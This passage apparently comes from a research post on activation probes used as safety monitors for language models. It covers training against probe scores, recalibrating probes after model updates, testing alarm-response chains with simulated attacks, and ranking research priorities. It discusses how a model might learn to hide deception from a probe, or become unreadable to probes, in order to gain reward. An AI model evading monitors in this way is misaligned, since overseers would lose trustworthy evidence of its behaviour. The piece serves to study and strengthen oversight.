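The complete system reduced false claims by 58%. Ten percentage points came from the model initially making fewer false claims. The other 48 came from corrections while the system was running, which also reduced false claims later in the same answer. The original model, with the same monitoring and corrections but no training, reduced false claims by about 31%, so much of the benefit didn't require training on probe scores. Goodfire also reports that the probe still works as a monitor after training. That is encouraging for factual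 errors but weak evidence about deception, where hiding the behaviour from the probe might be the easiest way to get the reward.

Opponents of training against probes want to keep them as an independent check. Developers can look inside a model for signs that training on its behaviour has gone wrong, but if training also rewards reassuring activations, they may have no independent evidence left. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz has called training against interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* accepts the objection to straightforward uses in language models but defends research on using interpretability in training. It argues that the human brain does something similar, because people can feel rewarded or distressed just by what they believe about a distant friend.

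Supporters of training against probes reply that all training relies on imperfect measures, and that experiments should determine how easily a model learns to evade a probe. This probably depends on the method. If the probe stays fixed during training, a new probe may still work afterward. Repeatedly training new probes to detect what the model has learned to hide puts much more pressure on it to become unreadable to any probe.

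Probes can also influence training less directly. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* used a probe to find the training examples responsible for a harmful behaviour in the open model OLMo 2 7B. Removing those examples and retraining substantially reduced the behaviour. This method doesn't reward the model for a low probe score, so training is less likely to teach it to evade the probe.

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) trains a small model against one set of probes, then checks whether separately trained probes can still detect toxic text. A similar test for deception would help resolve the dispute over training on probe scores. The probes reserved for testing should also use different layers, designs and training data, because similar probes could fail together. The training would succeed if an independent measure found less deception and the reserved probes caught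 as large a share of the remaining cases as they did in a model trained without probe scores. Until someone shows this, it seems safer to reserve deception and sabotage probes for testing, while continuing to experiment on smaller models.

### Maintenance after a model update

Resetting a probe's threshold on stored harmless examples after an update restores the old false positive rate, but not the share of harmful cases caught. Suppose that scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that the mean is 0 for harmless cases and 4 for harmful ones. A threshold with a false positive rate of 0.1% catches 82% of harmful cases. If an update lowers the harmful mean to 3, the probe catches only 46% at the same false positive rate, while AUROC falls only from 0.998 to 0.983.

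Developers need stored harmful examples, including recent ones, and a rule, fixed in advance, for when to retrain the probe. A useful study would follow one probe through a year of real model updates and compare leaving it unchanged, resetting only its threshold, and retraining it. The study should report how much each policy costs and how many harmful cases each one misses.

### Testing what happens after an alarm

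To test the response to alarms, a developer could, with authorisation, secretly insert harmless simulations of known attacks into the live system. For each one, the developer should record whether the second classifier confirms the alarm, whether a reviewer makes the right decision and whether the simulated attack is blocked in time.

If a probe catches 90% of the simulated attacks, the second classifier confirms 95% of those, reviewers act correctly on 80% of the confirmed cases, and 70% of those correct actions come in time, the system would stop 48% of the attacks. Raising the probe's detection rate to 99% would increase this to 53%, while raising the share of timely actions to 95% would increase it to 65%. Repeated tests would also show whether reviewers start dismissing real alarms after seeing many false ones.

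### Which research should come first

The lines of research differ in how much they could strengthen the chain from a harmful activity to its prevention. A reasonable order is:

1. **Benchmarks and red-teaming.** These would show whether probes catch dangerous cases that text monitors miss and how quickly attackers adapt. They would also reveal which of the other improvements are real.
2. **Realistic training data and hard negatives.** Better data could improve detection and reduce false alarms together, and fewer false alarms would let operators respond more firmly.
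3. **Maintenance and response tests.** These need little new science, and a failure at either point can cancel the benefit of an excellent probe. They rank third because they preserve or use a probe's accuracy without increasing it.
4. **Long agent sessions.** Serious harm will often take many steps, so the potential benefit is large, but researchers need better data before they can tell which methods work.
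5. **New probe designs.** These are cheap to try and have solved one major problem. Further gains look small unless they come with better validation data.
6. **Training on probe scores.** This could prevent some bad behaviour from arising at all, which no monitor can do. It ranks last because a mistake could make the monitor unreliable without anyone noticing.
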